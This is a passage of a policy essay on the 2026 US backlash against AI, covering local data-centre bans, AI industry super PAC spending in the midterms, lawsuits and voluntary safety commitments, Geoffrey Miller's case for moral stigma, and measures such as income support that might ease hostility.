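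Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody has proved Love Canal was ever a significant danger to anyone, citing follow-up studies that found no abnormal pattern of illness. But the law covers waste sites nationwide, and some of those were dangerous. The economists Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti found in *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health* (2011) that babies born to mothers living close to a site before its clean-up had a 20 to 25 per cent higher risk of birth defects. The EPA had also been drafting a law before the publicity began. The cascade probably made the law arrive sooner and cost more.

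Nuclear power is a clearer case of rules that didn't match the risks. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. People nearby received, on average, less radiation than a chest X-ray gives, and researchers have found no clear effect on their health. Regulators then demanded expensive changes to other reactors, including half-built ones. Better operator training and clearer control rooms were sensible. But for more than 30 years nobody began building a new reactor in the United States, and power companies went on burning coal, which kills hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution.

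Public alarm was only part of the reason. Companies had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. The example still shows that a rule's effects depend on what people do instead. If a town refuses a data centre and the company builds it beside a coal plant in another state, the town benefits but air pollution may increase.

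In a downturn, a wave of layoffs in one town could lead Congress to pass a law on AI within a couple of years, just as Love Canal led to one on toxic waste. The law might be based on the jobs that AI was replacing at the time, and it could still be in force decades later, when AI threatened different jobs.

### Data centres

Opponents of AI have had their greatest success against data centres. The research firm Data Center Watch counted 48 projects worth $156 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed in 2025. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. The average value per project fell from about $3.3 billion to $1.7 billion, so opponents were no longer concentrating on the largest ones. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups grew from 396 to 833 in the same three months.

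These totals make the opposition look more effective than it is, because they combine cancelled projects with late ones. An earlier count covering two years, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, put blocked projects at $18 billion and delayed ones at $46 billion. Some of the delayed projects would have been late anyway. Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, cites an estimate that half the data centres due to open in 2026 would miss their dates, and names trouble getting electricity as a big reason alongside local resistance.

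Local governments have acted faster than states to restrict data centres. *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (Lansing, 2026) reports that the number of local measures passed rose from 28 in December 2025 to nearly 600 a year later. Lansing favours moratoriums, and the count includes ordinary regulations as well as bans. Early in 2026, a statewide ban in Maine fell one vote short in the lower house. By June, state bills were struggling while local efforts were succeeding, according to *As data center worries grow, here is every US state* (Collins, 2026).

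New York became the first state to impose a pause in July, when its governor, Kathy Hochul, stopped permits for up to a year for data centres that use 50 megawatts of power or more. The state is supposed to use the time to write rules protecting electricity customers, the grid and the environment (Jackson and Bernard, 2026, *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*). Some legislators wanted to go further, and in early December a stricter bill was on its way to the governor (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*).

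On 3 November 2026, voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists 5 complete bans, 12 partial bans and 3 six-month pauses (all in Maine) among the approved measures. Nine of the 40 results had no legal force and only recorded whether residents supported or opposed data centres. The votes also took place only where the dispute had become serious enough to reach a ballot, so a national vote might be less lopsided.

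Voters had practical reasons for opposing data centres. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) mentions water, electricity, land and noise. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) links the results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds concern about local control. A local ban deals with these harms directly, though electricity bills can still rise if the data centre opens in the next county and draws on the same grid.

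Only 8 per cent of Americans who oppose data centres live near one, according to Fortune (2026). Many of the rest may object to AI itself, or to the companies behind it, and see a data centre as something they can stop. A local ban does little for them, because it doesn't protect a copywriter's job or make a chatbot safer for a teenager.

### AI money in the midterm elections

AI companies and their investors tried to influence the November elections, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns but cannot give the money to candidates. Companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't reveal their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

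The money went to two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which Anthropic supports, wants stronger safeguards.

The largest contest was a June primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future gained little from his defeat.

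By the autumn, the industry had become cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Groups linked to Leading the Future then spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after making data centres central to his campaign.

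These results don't prove that voters rejected candidates over AI. Democrats did well almost everywhere that night, gaining a net 262 seats in state legislatures, so most Republicans in close races would have struggled whoever paid for their advertisements. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, but that count doesn't separate the effect of the money from the effect of party. The ballot measures are better evidence of what people think about data centres, because they had no party label.

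### Do the new rules address what people fear?

Other measures deal with AI itself. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Education Week reported in September that New York City had banned generative AI for elementary and middle school pupils, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students.

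In the same month, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. A federal body called the Super Intelligence Force had already met in October and ordered a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models.

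In November, nonprofits including Public Citizen asked a court in San Francisco to stop five companies from developing more advanced AI. Claims Journal reported that the lawsuit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' warnings about AI's danger to humanity.

| Measure | What it could reduce | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Local data-centre bans | Noise, water use and loss of land in that town | Job losses and harm from AI products |
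| New York's pause | Strain on the grid and on household bills, if good rules follow | Data centres in neighbouring states |
| State safety laws such as the RAISE Act | Accidents and loss of control of AI | Job losses |
| Lawsuits over minors | Harm to children from chatbots | Harm to adults |
| School bans | Cheating and reliance on AI in class | Use at home |
| The White House accord | Poor safety checks inside companies | Job losses, and companies that ignore their promises |
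| The November lawsuit | Extinction and other catastrophes | Harm from AI that already exists |

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but none of these measures does much about that except the November lawsuit, which might slow job losses if it succeeded. A law on jobs would be hard to write because, although a government can easily identify a data centre, it would struggle to prove that software had replaced a particular worker, especially when the employer had simply stopped hiring. In a severe downturn, people could therefore win most of their disputes over AI and still have no help with job losses, the problem that worried them most.

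### Would moral stigma slow dangerous AI?

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller expects public outrage to slow AI more than any law would. His 2023 argument has four main steps.

1. AI will do things that outrage people, such as taking their jobs, producing abusive pornography and helping people to kill.
2. The outrage will turn into moral stigma, so that people see working on AI as shameful.
3. Stigma will cost AI companies staff, investors and suppliers, and will make strict laws easier to pass.
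4. Losing those things will slow the development of AI that can match humans at most tasks, all over the world.

The lawsuits over deaths and the widespread fear for jobs support the first step. The second step has hardly begun, since most anger is still directed at buildings, companies and a few executives.

Money is the biggest difficulty for the third step. The largest American technology companies planned to invest a record $725 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres, while polls about AI were consistently negative. Staff may be easier to influence. Hashim and Irwin report that Brockman dropped a planned gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected, but those employees kept building AI. Land and electricity have become harder to secure, mostly because councils refuse permits and grids are full, and few suppliers seem to be ashamed of the work.

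The fourth step requires stigma to spread everywhere, including to India and South Korea, where few people are mainly worried about AI. If American researchers became outcasts, some of their work could move to countries that would welcome them. Miller thinks shared moral disgust would make an international ban possible, but nobody has found a way to create that disgust in countries where most people like AI.

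Stigma could also drive the researchers most worried about safety out of AI companies. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 20 of whom worry a great deal about safety. If public shame persuades 15 of those 20 to leave, but only 5 of the other 80, the company loses a fifth of its researchers and three-quarters of those most likely to object to a reckless decision. Its work might then become slower but more dangerous.

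Miller opposes violence, which he thinks would discredit the movement. He has said that the right amount of stigma would pause AI for decades without anyone getting hurt, but nobody knows how to produce that amount. He also predicts that landlords will refuse to rent to AI researchers and that schools will turn away their children. Many of these researchers have never worked on anything dangerous, and neither have their children, so treating them this way would be scapegoating.

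### Blunt rules, radical movements and a swing back

Other people accept that a backlash is coming but expect it to produce bad policy. One worry is that angry voters will support rules that are blunt or merely symbolic. Several Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, whether they train AI or store hospital records. This is a blunt way to regulate AI, but it makes sense for a town worried about its grid, because a data centre's electricity use affects the grid whatever the building is for.

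Some rules are symbolic because politicians need to be seen to act. A government could require a warning label on every chatbot, which would cost companies almost nothing and do little for people who have lost their jobs. Politicians might then move on to other subjects, and critics of further regulation could say that the government had already dealt with AI.

Another worry is that radicals will take over the movement. The *Artificial Debates* blog predicts this and describes a professional campaign for a ban. In one sign of demand for stronger positions, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for a Senate seat in Michigan, called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI. That isn't a radical position if the danger is as great as many AI researchers think.

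The campaign against data centres would be hard to take over because it consists of hundreds of separate groups in 49 states, with members from both parties. A recession could make it easier if it gave the groups a common grievance and a national leader who blamed AI engineers as a class.

A third possibility is that restrictions go too far and voters then abandon them. The United States banned the sale of alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933, partly because the Depression had made the jobs and tax revenue from brewing more attractive. The same could happen to data-centre bans. A county with 15 per cent unemployment might reconsider a $2 billion project, especially if a neighbouring county was about to accept it.

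Residents who welcomed a data centre could come to resent it once the builders had left, because these sites usually provide few permanent jobs. A downturn could also set back safety laws, since companies would argue that the country should not burden one of its few growing industries.

### Do companies' responses make AI safer?

So far, companies have responded to the backlash mainly by changing how visible their activities are, rather than what they do.

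Leading the Future is spending to win a national rulebook that overrides state laws. This would make AI development less public by removing requirements such as those in the RAISE Act, unless Congress replaced them with something as strong. Public First's spending might make AI development safer if it helped to pass good laws, but a company that pays for regulation may prefer rules it can meet more easily than its rivals can. Anthropic has told a nonprofit linked to Public First not to use Anthropic's money on elections, though the wider network does campaign in them. In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

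Messages about jobs are even easier to change, since executives could stop forecasting heavy losses of office jobs. That might calm the public, but it would make no job safer and would give workers less warning. Companies would help more by publishing figures on which tasks their customers are automating, so that colleges and governments could prepare for the losses.

Payments to host communities can be fair compensation, but they don't affect the safety of AI. Their value also depends on who receives the money. Suppose a data centre adds $15 a month to the electricity bills of 10,000 households, or $1.8 million a year. If the company gives the town $2 million a year for a sports centre, the town gains overall, but a pensioner who never uses it is $180 a year worse off. If the company paid directly for the extra grid capacity instead, it would fix the problem people complained about. In November,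 voters in Perry, Ohio, required developers who want certain tax breaks to give the community financial guarantees.

Secrecy is the clearest example of a response that only makes development less visible. Jackson and Bernard describe advice from Cuyahoga County, Ohio, on recognising data-centre applications, which developers may label "light industrial" or a "technology park". Such labels may help get a permit past a busy council, but they are likely to make residents angrier when they find out, and to give them good reason to distrust the next company.

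Companies may also relocate or go to court. According to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*, developers have begun suing to overcome local opposition and have already won some cases. Companies are entitled to challenge unlawful decisions, but if courts repeatedly overturn local votes, residents may stop believing they have any redress. Moving a project to a place with weaker rules might reduce protests without making it any safer.

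Voluntary commitments could improve safety, depending on the details. An outside auditor would help if it could see the most capable models, publish its findings and expect the company to act on them, but it would help much less if the company could dismiss it for a critical report. The White House accord's minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027, so it is too early to judge them. Companies can also abandon voluntary commitments more easily in a downturn, when they look for costs to cut.

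Hiring has received less attention, though employees have more influence over AI companies than most protesters do. A company that fears stigma could recruit people who don't mind it, and it would then face fewer internal objections. It could also give worried staff a protected way to report problems to regulators, which would probably make development safer. The objections that led Brockman to drop his donation came from people inside OpenAI, who would have lost that influence if they had resigned.

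### What might reduce a backlash

Reducing a backlash is worthwhile only if it doesn't mean ignoring people who are right. Income support, a share in the gains from AI and real redress can all ease both the anger and the problem behind it, but the evidence for them is uneven.

The best evidence on income support concerns jobs lost to foreign competition. In *Costly Jobs* (2011), the political scientist Yotam Margalit found that American voters punished the president's party more for these losses than for other job losses. Between 2000 and 2004, the effect was smaller in areas where the government had approved more of the affected workers for retraining and income assistance. These areas may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that such help can weaken a political reaction even when workers have someone to blame.

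A government that cut benefits during a slump could increase the backlash against AI. The economist Thiemo Fetzer, in *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019), found that support for the UK Independence Party rose more among people and in places that lost more from welfare cuts after 2010. His finding fits the evidence on poor relief and the riots of 1830.

Money probably won't satisfy everyone, since most workers in Julian Jacobs's survey valued their jobs for more than the pay. An accountant who loses her career may need another one that people respect, which a monthly payment can't provide. Retraining could help, but only if employers are hiring, and in a severe downturn they might not be.

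More ambitiously, governments could share the gains from AI by taxing AI companies' profits to pay every citizen a dividend, or by giving workers shares in the firms that automate their jobs. No country has tried this with AI on a large scale, so there is no direct evidence about how it would affect hostility to AI. If a crash in AI investment caused the downturn, profits would disappear just when people needed the money, and a fund that held only AI shares would be worth little. A government would do better to build up the fund before a downturn and invest it in more than AI.

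Real redress means a complaint can change the outcome. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters to approve very large developments and has set enforceable standards for their effects. People hurt by automated decisions could similarly have a right to an explanation and an appeal to a named official, which would also help close the accountability gap. Nobody has measured whether such rights prevent threats or violence. Researchers could start by comparing threats against councillors in towns that voted on data centres with threats in similar towns where the council decided alone.

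Better information would help too, if officials explained it. The Love Canal residents had test results but nobody to tell them what the numbers meant. Kuran and Sunstein recommend that scientists review the evidence before the government acts on it, that agencies compare the costs and benefits of new rules, and that the public be able to look up reliable facts about risks.

Kuran and Sunstein also want to protect civil servants from mass demands for new regulation, which is a riskier idea for AI. That protection could prevent a repeat of the worst decisions about Love Canal, but it would also make officials harder for the public to reach. Many Americans already doubt that their government will regulate AI effectively, and they might see this as proof that the companies had won. An agency could instead publish its evidence, hold a public hearing and give written reasons when it rejects a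 popular demand.
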